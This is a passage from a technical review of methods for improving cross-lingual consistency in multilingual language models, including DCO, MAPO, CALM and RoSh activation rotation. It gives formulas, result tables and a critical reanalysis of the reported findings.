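$$r_1(y \mid x_1) = \sum_{x_2,\, y_2} \tau(y \mid y_2)\; p_2(y_2 \mid x_2)\; \tau(x_2 \mid x_1)$$

The sum covers every possible translation $x_2$ of the question and every answer $y_2$ to that translation. If translation is perfect and one-to-one, only one term remains, and the round-trip probability equals the probability the model assigns to the translated answer given the translated question.

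Requiring the two distributions to be identical would be too strict. Gemma 3 12B gives "Paris" a probability of 90% after "The capital of France is" but only 13% after the German equivalent, even though nobody would say that it has forgotten the capital in German. Probabilities like these also depend on how a language splits into tokens and how many other ways there are to continue the sentence. The definition therefore allows an adjustment. The model is consistent on a question, to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, if there is some power $T > 0$ for which

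$$D\bigl(p_1 \,\|\, r_1^{\,T}\bigr) \le \varepsilon$$

and the same holds starting from the other language. Here $D$ is a divergence such as KL, and $r_1^{\,T}$ means the round-trip probabilities raised to the power $T$ and rescaled to add up to one. This is temperature scaling again, with a temperature of $1/T$. For example, squaring (0.8, 0.2) and rescaling gives (0.94, 0.06), so a model that is 94% sure in one language and 80% sure in the other counts as perfectly consistent.

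For a true-or-false claim, some power will make the two distributions match exactly if and only if they favour the same answer, so perfect consistency just means that the top answers agree. The definition is stricter when there are more candidate answers, because a single power has to fit the gaps between all of them.

Nobody can sum over every text a model might write, so Liu and colleagues measure consistency with RankC in their main experiments.

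### Direct consistency optimisation

The training method starts from two aims. The new model should give high probability to answers that the round trip also favours, and it should stay close to the original model. Let $\rho_1$ be the frozen original model's answer distribution for a question in the first language, $r_1$ that same frozen model's round-trip distribution, and $\pi$ the distribution to be learned. The loss for the question is

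$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho_1) \;-\; \beta_1 \sum_y \pi(y) \log r_1(y)$$

The first term grows as the model moves away from the original. The second rewards answers that are likely on the round trip, with a weight $\beta_1$ that the developer chooses. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting the logarithms gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho_1(y)\, r_1(y)^{\beta_1}}$$

Apart from a constant, this is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the expression under the line, rescaled to add up to one. A KL divergence is lowest when the two distributions are equal, so the best possible $\pi$ is

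$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\rho_1(y)\, r_1(y)^{\beta_1}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ does the rescaling. With perfect translation, the target is simply the model's original answer distribution in one language multiplied by its distribution in the other. At $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 1$ both languages get the same target.

Suppose the model gives a claim a 90% chance of being true when asked in English and 40% when asked in Japanese:

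| Answer | English | Japanese | Product | Target in both languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| False | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Training changes the Japanese answer to match the English one because the model was more confident in the English answer. If the English answer accepts a false claim that the Japanese answer rejects, training will make the Japanese answer wrong too.

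Liu and colleagues call the target a weighted geometric mean, but with both weights at 1 it is a plain product, which gives more extreme probabilities. The geometric mean of the two distributions above would be (0.71, 0.29). The product also changes predictions that already agree across languages. If the model is 80% sure of an answer in both languages, the product raises that to 94%, while the geometric mean leaves it at 80%.

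The effect is stronger with more languages. If a model is 60% sure of an answer in each of 12 languages and every weight is 1, multiplying the distributions gives a target of 99%. This treats the 12 answers as independent evidence, but they come from one model, and the accuracy figures for GPT-6.1, Jev and Qwen suggest that models tend to make the same mistakes in different languages. A model trained this way could well become overconfident. Liu and colleagues report consistency and accuracy but not calibration, so a fact-checking service that relies on confidence thresholds would have to test calibration itself.

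Minimising the loss directly is expensive, because the program has to sample new answers from the model after every update. Direct consistency optimisation (DCO) avoids this by using the formula for the target. It computes the target from the frozen model and trains the new model's scores $z$ to match its logarithm:

$$\sum_y \bigl|\, z(y \mid x_1) - \log \rho_1(y) - \beta_1 \log r_1(y) \,\bigr|$$

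In the example, the scores should be −1.02 for *true* and −2.81 for *false*, which softmax turns into probabilities of 86% and 14%. Training needs questions and candidate answers in both languages, but no one has to mark which candidate is right.

DCO trains the model's outputs in both languages toward a target that stays fixed throughout training, whereas the penalties for encoders compare the model's two current outputs.

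### Results on three tests

Liu and colleagues tested DCO on three collections of translated questions. MMMLU has four-option questions on academic and professional subjects, and XCSQA has five-option questions on common sense. The model answers both with an option letter. BMLAMA is the set of factual statements used to introduce RankC, and the model answers with a word or name. The table shows the changes after training on English and one other language at a time, averaged over the other languages. The accuracy figures exclude English.

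| Model | MMMLU: RankC | MMMLU: accuracy | XCSQA: RankC | XCSQA: accuracy | BMLAMA: RankC | BMLAMA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | +12.6 | +8.5 | +6.8 | +4.7 | +15.4 | +14.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +7.2 | +1.4 | +4.6 | +3.6 | +16.7 | +17.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | +4.8 | +1.7 | +7.1 | +3.8 | +16.2 | +14.5 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | +5.3 | +0.5 | +6.4 | +3.7 | +12.3 | +12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +12.1 | +3.0 | +9.1 | +1.3 | +15.7 | +17.6 |

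English accuracy changed by at most 2.5 points on MMMLU and XCSQA, and rose by 1.4 to 8.1 points on BMLAMA.

On BMLAMA, consistency and accuracy rose by similar amounts, so much of the new agreement may come from more correct answers. On MMMLU, Aya's RankC rose by 5.3 points, while its accuracy rose by only half a point, both in English and in the other languages. Aya was more often right or wrong on the same questions in both languages being compared, or it ranked the options it didn't choose more similarly.

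Accuracy can rise without labels because models tend to be less confident when they are wrong. Liu and colleagues found that the entropy of Qwen2.5 14B's answers on MMMLU averaged 0.41 when it was right and 0.98 when it was wrong, where 1.39 would mean an even split among the four options. A low-confidence wrong answer has little influence on the product, so the confident right answer usually determines the result.

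The training target, the product of the original distributions, would be right on 77.0% of questions, compared with 72.5% for the original model in English. A model that learned this target perfectly would reach 77.0% in every language. After joint training in 12 languages, the model reached 76.5% in English but averaged only 67.7% in the other languages.

### Swahili and Yoruba

The product is less reliable when the model is weak in one of the languages. Most of the models scored at about chance level on MMMLU in Swahili and Yoruba, so Liu and colleagues left these languages out of the joint training and paired each one with English separately. They tried three settings of the weights, keeping $\beta_1\beta_2 = 1$ so that the two targets would still meet the definition of consistency. Anchoring on English gives the other language a weight of 0.1 in the English target and English a weight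 of 10 in the other language's target.

| Pair and weights | Change in English accuracy | Change in the other language's accuracy | RankC before | RankC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili, equal | −4.8 | +2.3 | 49.4 | 59.2 |
| Swahili, anchored on Swahili | −11.7 | +0.2 | 49.4 | 59.5 |
| Swahili, anchored on English | slight rise | +4.2 | 49.4 | 56.6 |
| Yoruba, equal | −15.9 | −1.2 | 45.7 | 57.2 |
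| Yoruba, anchored on Yoruba | −20.0 | −1.2 | 45.7 | 55.4 |
| Yoruba, anchored on English | +3.0 | +1.4 | 45.7 | 51.7 |

With equal weights, the Yoruba model's consistency rose by 11.5 points, but its accuracy fell in both languages. Anchoring on English gave the smallest rise in consistency but the only gains in accuracy, so choosing a model by RankC alone would have meant missing those gains.

The 16-point loss in English also shows a limit to the argument from entropy. If the model had spread its probability evenly over the four options in Yoruba, multiplying the English probabilities by the Yoruba ones would not have changed the English answers. The model must often have been confident enough in a wrong Yoruba answer to override a right English one, perhaps because it favoured a particular letter.

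Anchoring protects the English predictions but can distort confidence in the other language. In the earlier example, where the model gives 90% in English and 40% in the other language, the English target stays at 90% while the other target rises above 99.9999%. These targets still meet the definition of consistency, because raising the English odds to the power of 10 gives the odds in the other language.

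Even in the best setting, anchoring on English changed 54% of the model's Swahili answers but raised accuracy by only 4.2 points, so most of the changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another or cancelled out. Liu and colleagues recommend tracking the share of changed answers in each language. If the language that should stay stable is changing a lot, its target needs to give less weight to the other language. They also point out that the anchor should be whichever language the model handles best, which need not be English.

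### English as the reference: MAPO

Most rival methods use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\rho$ the frozen original model, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\rho(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, compared with the original model. (The $\beta$ here controls how far the model may drift and has nothing to do with DCO's weights.) A developer can use DPO for consistency by choosing the pairs so that the preferred answer is the one that agrees with other languages.

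English-pivot methods take English as the reference. *MAPO* (She, Zou and colleagues, 2024) has a model write several solutions to a maths problem in, say, Bengali, and one in English. A translation model then calculates how probable the English solution is as a translation of each Bengali one. In each pair of Bengali solutions, the one with the higher probability is marked as preferred. The method doesn't require an answer key, but it will reward a Bengali solution that repeats a mistake in the English one.

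In one example, 182 students want mashed potatoes on the menu, and 166 more than that want bacon. Before training, the model added the numbers in English and got 348, but subtracted them in Chinese and got 16. After training, it added them in Chinese too.

MAPO raised the average accuracy of MathOctopus, a seven-billion-weight model, from 41.2% to 57.4% on MSVAMP, a set of maths problems in ten languages. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions, which unlike MAPO requires knowing the right answers, reached 48.7%. On another set, MGSM, MAPO raised average accuracy only from 39.5% to 41.6%, and accuracy in English fell from 52.0% to 45.6%.

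She et al. also report higher directional consistency towards English after training, meaning that of the problems the model solved in another language, it solved a larger share in English. But English accuracy on MSVAMP rose from 46.4% to 58.4%, which would tend to raise that share even if the model treated the languages no more alike than before.

When the pairs came from problems already used to fine-tune the model, accuracy on MSVAMP fell to 31.6%, below where it began. The model had partly memorised the solutions to those problems and wrote nearly the same one each time, so the members of each pair differed little.

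### A vote across languages: CALM

A model's English answer isn't always right, and the model may know some facts better in another language. *CALM* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the model answer each question three times in each language, with a written explanation. It treats the most common answer across all languages as preferred and every other answer as rejected. It then translates each preferred response into the language of the rejected response it is paired with, and trains the model on the pairs with DPO.

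After training with votes from English, Chinese and French, Llama 3 8B's average accuracy on XCSQA rose from 58.8% to 62.7% across six languages, three of which were not used in training. Its consistency rose from 57.7% to 61.1%. Mistral 7B improved more, with accuracy rising from 50.5% to 58.1% and consistency from 50.5% to 57.3%.

The majority answer is sometimes wrong, and Wang and colleagues tested how much this matters by keeping only the pairs whose preferred answer was correct. The filter didn't improve results. On English medical questions, Llama scored 62.5% with it and 63.5% without it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a wrong preferred answer can still come with better reasoning. In one example, the question is what a farmer who can raise a good chicken wasn't ready to "move up" to, and the right answer is a cow. The majority answer was a rooster and the rejected answer was a hen,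 but the majority answer's explanation correctly described the farmer as moving on to something harder. A simpler explanation for the result is that the filter also removed much of the training data.

CALM did less well in Liu and colleagues' joint training, where it took a vote among answers to MMMLU questions in 12 languages. The table compares it with DCO and with ordinary DPO, which used the correct answers and no consistency term. Each cell gives the change in RankC, then the change in accuracy outside English.

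| Model | CALM | DCO | DPO on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | +4.2 / +4.1 | +10.6 / +9.6 | +12.3 / +13.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +3.0 / 0.0 | +6.5 / +2.5 | +6.5 / +3.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | +0.3 / −1.1 | +2.7 / +1.3 | +3.0 / +4.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | +1.4 / −2.1 | +5.3 / +0.5 | +1.3 / +2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.0 / −5.0 | +9.4 / +7.6 | +10.1 / +8.8 |

Training on correct answers made four of the five models at least as consistent as DCO did, and all five more accurate. A developer who has labelled questions in every language should therefore train on those first, and can then apply DCO. Adding DCO raised Llama's total gain in RankC from 10.1 to 13.8 points. The paper says that the combination gave the highest consistency for every model, but in its own results Aya gained 3.1 points from the combination and 5.3 from DCO alone.

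### The methods on equal terms

The original papers on MAPO, CALM and DCO used different models, languages and tests. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, from September 2026, compares the three methods on the same models (Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Aya Expanse 8B) and benchmarks (MMMLU, XCSQA and BMLAMA), with the same prompts, candidates and training questions. All translations of a question go into either the training set or the test set, so no model trains on a translation of a test question. The study also tests INCLINE, a method covered in a later section that adjusts a model's internal states at run time.

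For training in all languages at once, the changes in RankC and in average accuracy were:

| Model | Test | CALM | English-pivot | DCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | BMLAMA | +2.3 / +2.1 | +21.0 / +18.1 | +15.6 / +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMMLU | +2.4 / +1.2 | +1.2 / −0.3 | +8.9 / +2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | XCSQA | +0.6 / 0.0 | −1.4 / −13.4 | +10.1 / +5.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | BMLAMA | +0.2 / +0.3 | +2.1 / +1.8 | +20.4 / +19.6 |
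| Gemma 3 4B | MMMLU | +1.1 / −0.3 | +5.3 / −2.4 | +11.6 / +0.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | XCSQA | +0.5 / −0.4 | +0.9 / −1.5 | +15.8 / +5.8 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | BMLAMA | +0.4 / +0.3 | +11.6 / +9.8 | +12.9 / +12.6 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | MMMLU | +2.2 / −0.6 | +0.2 / −0.6 | +9.0 / +0.9 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | XCSQA | +0.1 / −0.2 | −0.1 / −1.1 | +7.5 / +2.6 |

DCO raised consistency in all nine cases, and in all nine again when the researchers trained on English and one other language at a time. Average accuracy rose in 17 of these 18 cases, but accuracy in individual languages sometimes fell. On XCSQA, joint training lowered Qwen's English accuracy from 84.0% to 79.5%, though that is a difference of nine questions out of 200.

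English-pivot training worked best for Qwen on BMLAMA but failed on several of the multiple-choice tests. Training on English and one other language lowered Qwen's RankC on MMMLU by 7.9 points and its accuracy by 11.3 points. Gemma became more consistent on MMMLU but less accurate. The researchers suggest that a model can learn from a preference for "Madrid" over "Vienna" but will learn little from a preference for "B" over "C" unless it connects each letter with its option.

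The comparison uses a simplified version of MAPO that prefers the translated English answer whenever the two languages disagree. The original method uses a translation model to score reasoning, but here the answers are option letters, so there is no reasoning to score. This makes the comparison an unfair test of MAPO as She and colleagues designed it. The result is evidence against copying English answers on multiple-choice tests, but it has little bearing on MAPO's gains in maths.

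CALM's gains were small throughout. Its preferred answers were right only 39% to 60% of the time, depending on the model and the test, which the researchers attribute to votes from languages in which the models perform poorly. The original experiments used three voting languages, all with plenty of training text, while this comparison used 15 to 17, including Swahili on two of the tests. The figure is also low partly because a pair of preferred and rejected answers exists only where the model's answers differ, which excludes the easy questions on which all the languages agree. The researchers don't report how much more often the preferred answer is right than the rejected one, which is what matters for training.

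This comparison favours DCO, partly because three of the five researchers also worked on it, but mainly because DCO trains the model on the probabilities of all kinds of candidates and RankC scores the ranking of all the candidates. The other methods act on whichever answers the model chose, so they may improve top-answer agreement by more than their RankC scores reflect. This problem doesn't affect the accuracy figures, where DCO also leads in every row except Qwen on BMLAMA.

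### Rewarding matching final answers

People mostly use generative models to write text rather than choose from listed answers. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* applies the idea to maths solutions of any length. The model itself translates 1,000 English problems into ten other languages, then writes 32 solutions to each version. Each solution's reward depends only on its final number, and equals the logarithm of that number's share of the answers in a reference set of solutions. If 60% of the reference solutions end in 42 and 10% end in 40, a solution ending in 42 gets a reward of −0.5 and one ending in 40 gets −2.3. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to produce solutions with high rewards.

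The reference set can be the solutions in the same language, in English or in all languages together. Qwen2.5 7B began at 44.2% on MGSM and reached 48.8% with same-language solutions, 61.0% with English and 59.6% with all languages. Agreement between languages therefore helped much more than agreement within one. English did slightly better than the pooled vote, but the model was already much better at maths in English than in any other language. The pooled vote would presumably be safer where that isn't so.

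Part of the improvement may come from learning to present answers in the expected form rather than from better reasoning. Before training, Qwen scored 37.4% in Russian and 54.8% in Thai, even though it has surely seen far more Russian, and formatting failures could explain this. Training on Bengali alone raised accuracy in the other languages by 15.6 points, which would also make sense if the model was mostly learning how to finish an answer. In the COPSD experiments, the share of correctly formatted answers rose and fell with accuracy during training.

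Liu and colleagues also tried their original loss on free-form solutions, in a small experiment with English and Chinese. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy rose from 89.2% to 90.0% in English and from 83.6% to 86.8% in Chinese. Consistency, measured as the number of problems solved in both languages divided by the number solved in at least one, rose from 84.7% to 86.9%. But this measure rises with accuracy, and if the model's mistakes in the two languages were independent, the accuracy gains alone would have raised it by 3.2 points, more than the observed 2.2. The experiment shows that the method can improve free-form answers, but not that it makes them more consistent than their accuracy would imply.

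### Do the gains carry over to other questions?

The two main studies of DCO seem to disagree about this. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 14B on 390 questions from a single MMMLU subject, high school microeconomics, and found large gains in anatomy, genetics and mathematics. They conclude that DCO generalises well. The September 2026 comparison trained on one dataset and tested on another, and concludes that transfer is limited. Side by side, the results fit together better than the conclusions do:

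| DCO training data | Form of the answers | Test data | Change in RankC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU, microeconomics | letters A–D | four other MMMLU subjects | +10.3 to +11.4 |
| XCSQA | letters A–E | MMMLU | +4.0 to +7.2 |
| BMLAMA | words and names | MMMLU | +0.1 to +0.8 |

Training on MMMLU itself raised RankC by 7.3 to 12.1 points for the three models in the comparison. Training on XCSQA therefore gave them very roughly half to three quarters of that gain, and training on BMLAMA gave them almost none of it.

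The gains shrink as the answer format in training differs more from the test's. A change of subject seems to matter much less. After the model was trained on 390 microeconomics questions, its accuracy on college mathematics rose from 37.5% to 49.9% in languages other than English, while English stayed at about 57%. Those questions can't have taught the model college mathematics, so it probably learned to choose among lettered options in other languages as it already did in English, which let it use mathematics it already knew.

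Results for other methods mostly fit this explanation. CALM training on medical questions raised Llama's scores on XCSQA by 0.3 to 1.9 points, and training on XCSQA helped about as much on the medical questions. Both datasets use option letters as answers. MAPO's gains on one set of maths problems carried over to another, and the answers in both sets were numbers.

The self-consistency training is a partial exception. It used only school maths problems, yet it also raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B from 28.2% to 32.9% on mGPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The model wrote out its reasoning in both training and testing, so practice in reasoning in each language may carry over even where the form of the final answer doesn't. In the same experiments, LIDR, an English-pivot method trained with DPO, raised accuracy on MGSM but lowered it in eight of nine results on mGPQA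 and two other maths tests.

The evidence that format is the cause is indirect. XCSQA and BMLAMA also differ in their subject matter and in the languages each shares with MMMLU, and the microeconomics experiment used a model twice the size of the others. A more direct test would be to train a model on versions of one set of questions with lettered options, then test it on versions where it has to write out the answer.

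The safest course for a developer of a fact-checking system is to train on claims in the form users will submit, with verdicts in the form the system will give. None of these studies trained a generative model to judge claims, so it is unknown how much DCO would help with that task.

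## Correcting a model's internal states at run time

A run-time correction changes a model's activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer while the model processes a question, without changing its weights. Such corrections take little compute, and researchers can also use them to test explanations of the inconsistency. If one fixed adjustment to the Arabic activations makes a model judge Arabic claims correctly, the activations probably already contained the information in a form that the model's later layers couldn't use.

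### A model's verdict and what a probe can find

Ahmad and colleagues tested this with a method called RoSh (rotation and shift). They gave eight generative models 1,500 claims, half of them true, in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish.

Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score for TRUE, relative to FALSE, than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold between the two verdicts, which is useful because several models strongly favour one verdict in some languages. But this also means that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that users see the right verdict.

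The models averaged 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages. To find out where the difference arises, Ahmad and colleagues trained a probe for each language, a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is true using only the activations at one layer. They trained each probe on half of the claims and tested it on the rest. In Arabic, the verdicts of the smallest model, Llama-3B, had an AUROC of 0.523, barely better than guessing, while the probe had an AUROC of 0.871.

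| Average AUROC | English | Other languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.935 | 0.910 | 0.026 |
| Model's own verdict | 0.870 | 0.823 | 0.046 |
| Lost between probe and verdict | 0.066 | 0.086 | 0.021 |

The gap of 0.046 has two parts of similar size. About 0.026 comes from a weaker representation, since even the probe does worse outside English. The other 0.021 is read-out loss, which means the model uses the information in its activations less well outside English. (The differences are calculated from unrounded figures.)

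A probe learns from labelled examples, so its success doesn't show that the model uses that information to judge whether a claim is true. The probe may also have learned patterns in these particular kinds of claim. The comparison with English reduces this problem, because the English probe had the same advantage.

### The shift and the rotation

Ahmad and colleagues suspected that the model represents whether an Arabic claim is true along a direction that its output step does not use. They illustrate this with vectors of three numbers and a model whose score is the first number.

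| Claim | English | Arabic | Arabic, minus its average | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (2, 1, 0) | (4, 7, 0) | (−1, 2, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| True | (2, −1, 0) | (6, 7, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |
| False | (−2, 1, 0) | (4, 3, 0) | (−1, −2, 0) | (−2, 1, 0) |
| False | (−2, −1, 0) | (6, 3, 0) | (1, −2, 0) | (−2, −1, 0) |

In English, true claims score 2 and false ones −2. In Arabic, both kinds score 4 or 6, so the AUROC is 0.5, even though the second number in each vector separates them perfectly. RoSh subtracts the Arabic average, (5, 5, 0), rotates the result 90 degrees clockwise, and adds the English average, which here is zero. Each Arabic vector then matches its English counterpart exactly. A shift alone couldn't do this, because it moves every vector by the same amount, so the true and false claims stay separated in the same direction.

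In a real model, the correction to an activation $h$ in language $\ell$ is

$$h \leftarrow (h - \mu_\ell)\,R + \mu_{\text{en}}$$

where $\mu_\ell$ and $\mu_{\text{en}}$ are the average activations in that language and in English. If the rows of $A$ are the centred activations for the foreign-language claims and the rows of $B$ are those for the same claims in English, the best $R$ minimises

$$\|AR - B\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^\top R = I$$

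The condition restricts $R$ to rotations and reflections. Finding the best $R$ under this condition is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has had an exact solution since 1966. The solution is $R = UV^\top$, where $U \Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $A^\top B$. The fit needs 750 pairs of translated claims and no gradient training.

Fitting the correction doesn't use truth labels either, but choosing the layers does. A search tries the correction at 12 to 27 layers, keeps the layer where it raises AUROC most on labelled claims, and repeats with that correction in place, up to three layers in total. The correction acts only at the position where the model is about to give its verdict.

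A rotation preserves all distances and can be reversed, so it can't add or remove information about a claim. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that any gain must come from better use of information the activation already had. They also rule out that the map helps by removing clutter, but this goes too far. In the example, the rotation moves the irrelevant difference between 4 and 6 into the second number, which the output step ignores, so the clutter still exists but no longer affects the answer.

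### How much RoSh recovers

The table gives results on the 750 claims that Ahmad and colleagues held out. Directional consistency is from English to the other languages.

| Model | AUROC, English | AUROC, others before | AUROC, others after | Gap closed | Directional consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.857 | 0.740 | 0.829 | 76% | 75.0% → 84.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.834 | 0.704 | 0.809 | 80% | 71.5% → 80.6% |
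| Gemma-9B | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.865 | 69% | 87.9% → 90.5% |
| Mistral-24B | 0.888 | 0.866 | 0.878 | 53% | 88.3% → 89.8% |
| Gemma-27B | 0.860 | 0.833 | 0.844 | 42% | 83.9% → 85.1% |
| Qwen-32B | 0.885 | 0.879 | 0.889 | over 100% | 90.3% → 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 0.875 | 0.861 | 0.872 | 80% | 88.2% → 89.2% |
| Llama-70B | 0.879 | 0.865 | 0.883 | over 100% | 89.5% → 91.5% |

On average, RoSh closed 75% of the gap and raised directional consistency from 84.3% to 87.7%. It improved scores for 51 of the 56 model-language combinations, and the largest drop was 0.005. Llama-3B's Arabic score rose from 0.523 to 0.841 and Mistral-7B's Portuguese score from 0.646 to 0.896, but Mistral-7B's Arabic score reached only 0.674. The two smallest models accounted for more than two thirds of the total improvement.

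DeepSeek's reported averages, 0.861 before the correction and 0.872 after it, don't match its scores in the seven languages, which average 0.830 and 0.840. If the scores for the individual languages are right, RoSh closed 22% of DeepSeek's gap, and the average share closed over the eight models falls from 75% to 68%.

The accuracy and consistency figures also differ from what a user would see. Ahmad and colleagues count a claim as judged true if its score is above the median for that language, which works because half of the claims are true. A fact-checking service doesn't receive such an even mix, and an uncorrected tendency to answer TRUE in one language would still produce conflicting verdicts between languages. With the median as the cutoff, accuracy outside English rose from 72.7% to 75.7%, which would itself tend to raise directional consistency.

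After the correction, verdicts outside English scored 0.051 below the probe, compared with 0.066 in English, so RoSh did more than remove the extra read-out loss. One reason may be that the layer search used labels to find whatever raised the score in each language, while English had no equivalent search. Some of the recovered gap could come from this tuning.

### Tests of the rotation

Ahmad and colleagues ran controls that each changed one part of the method. These are the averages outside English:

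| Correction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.820 |
| RoSh | 0.853 |
| Rotation only | 0.844 |
| Shift only | 0.834 |
| Random shift of the same size | 0.819 |
| RoSh at the wrong layer | 0.793 |
| Unconstrained linear map | 0.786 |
| Random rotation | 0.658 |
| Rotation fitted to scrambled pairs | 0.621 |

In the scrambled-pairs control, they matched each foreign-language claim with a random English one before fitting the rotation. The result was far worse than no correction, so the rotation depends on matching each claim with its own translation. But almost any wrong rotation badly damages an activation, as the random-rotation control shows, so these two controls are fairly easy to beat. Testing the rotation and the shift separately is more informative. Each helps by itself, and the rotation helps more.

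The unconstrained map is the best linear fit to the same pairs without requiring $R^\top R = I$, so it can stretch some directions and shrink others. With 750 pairs and at least 3,072 dimensions, it can fit the training claims closely and still distort new ones. It also deletes any part of a new activation outside the directions covered by the training claims. This part is at most 1.7% of the activation, so most of the damage probably comes from the stretching. Ahmad and colleagues describe only one strength of regularisation for this map, and stronger regularisation might have worked better.

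RoSh has a related weakness because 750 pairs leave much of the rotation undetermined. But when the team refitted two models with the solution closest to no rotation, their average AUROC changed by less than 0.001.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) used models that had each learned a single language. A rotation fitted on news text carried facts from an English model into French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models. It also worked for several kinds of fact without being refitted. Models trained separately can therefore arrange some facts in similar ways, which makes a rotation between languages inside one model more plausible.

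### What kind of claims?

Ahmad and colleagues describe their claims as a mix of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts, and report that the gap is equally wide for both. But their appendix lists all 1,500 claims as coming from 18 sentence templates in BMLAMA, and they don't report the separate results for news that they promised. Twin cities account for 573 claims, shared borders for 308 and official languages for 217. A typical false claim is "Croatia shares border with Bulgaria." The results are therefore mainly evidence about short geographical statements and provide little evidence about rumours or political claims.

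The templates also produce bad grammar in some languages. In Polish, they leave the second country's name in its dictionary form where the sentence requires a different ending. Such errors may cause some of the measured weakness outside English.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested RoSh on mParaRel and on KLAR, another set of factual questions. They compared RoSh with latent-space intervention, which Ghorbanpour, Fierro and colleagues published in 2026. That method trains small networks called autoencoders to compress each layer's activations into a space where activations from different languages align.

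| Test | Method | Change in accuracy | Change in agreement with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLAR, three models | Latent-space intervention | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| KLAR, three models | RoSh | +5.6 | +5.5 |
| mParaRel, Aya 8B | Latent-space intervention | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| mParaRel, Aya 8B | RoSh | not reported | +2.2 |

RoSh's gains are much larger than those of latent-space intervention, but the figures for latent-space intervention come from that method's own paper, which divided the questions differently. On KLAR, RoSh raised accuracy and agreement by almost the same amount, so better accuracy may explain most of the new agreement. In a further mParaRel test, limited to questions Qwen3 8B answered correctly in English, RoSh raised the model's accuracy in the other languages from 87.8% to 89.1%, while a rotation fitted to scrambled pairs lowered accuracy.

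### INCLINE and false consistency

INCLINE is an older method that resembles the unconstrained map. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Language Gaps in Large Language Models with Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Intervention*, fitted a matrix $W$ for each layer and language, using 500 sentences with their English translations. At run time, INCLINE changes the activation of the question's last token at every layer:

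$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha W h$$

Here $Wh$ estimates what the activation would have been in English. The developer chooses the strength $\alpha$, between −1 and 1, by testing each language and task. A negative $\alpha$ moves the activation away from the English estimate, so a gain after tuning isn't always evidence that moving closer to English helped.

INCLINE raised BLOOMZ 7B's average accuracy from 75.0% to 79.9% on a test of story endings and from 46.5% to 48.1% on XNLI. Translating the XNLI questions into English with Google Translate gave 50.7%.

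*A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* tested INCLINE alongside the post-training methods and did not reproduce these gains. On MMMLU and XCSQA, INCLINE changed RankC and accuracy by less than half a point for all three models. On BMLAMA, it lowered both scores for every model, and Aya's fell by about 16 points each. The researchers suggest that INCLINE is sensitive to its settings and to the text used to fit it.

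INCLINE failed more badly when it was fitted on BMLAMA and tested on MMMLU. Aya's RankC rose by 26.5 points, but its accuracy fell by 27.2 points to about 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options. The model had started to give the same option letter for nearly every question, so its answers matched across languages.

This comparison did not include RoSh. Its rotation can't delete information, whereas INCLINE's matrix can, but the scrambled-pairs control shows that keeping the information doesn't guarantee useful answers. A fair test would fit RoSh on one kind of question and apply it to another.

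### One map for every language

INCLINE needs a separate set of matrices for each language. Sun and Moens (2026), in *Cross-lingual Representation Learning via Centroid Intervention Fusion*, combine them into one set that serves every language. They write each matrix as $W_s = I + \Delta_s$, where $I$ makes no change and $\Delta_s$ is the correction for language $s$. They average the corrections, discard those furthest from the average, and average the rest to get $\bar{\Delta}$. The run-time step is then

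$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \bar{\Delta} h$$

Average accuracy on XNLI across four model families was 56.1% without correction, 58.5% with INCLINE and 60.3% with the shared map. The shared map beat INCLINE on all eight tests, though translating the questions into English did better than the shared map on four of them.

This suggests that different languages need partly the same correction. Another explanation is that averaging reduces large random errors in each language's matrix. Averaging without discarding any languages already gave 59.3% on XNLI, which fits either explanation. Sun and Moens report accuracy, not agreement between languages.

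### Steering with a fixed vector

Steering adds the same vector to the activations for every question, so it shifts them without rotating them. *ORBIT* (Trieu, Nguyen-Tran and colleagues, 2026) applies steering to small models that check claims against text and an image. The researchers translated the claims and the written evidence into eight languages and, including English, tested all 81 pairings of claim language and evidence language. For each language, they computed the average difference between its activations and the English ones on 372 examples, then added that difference at run time.

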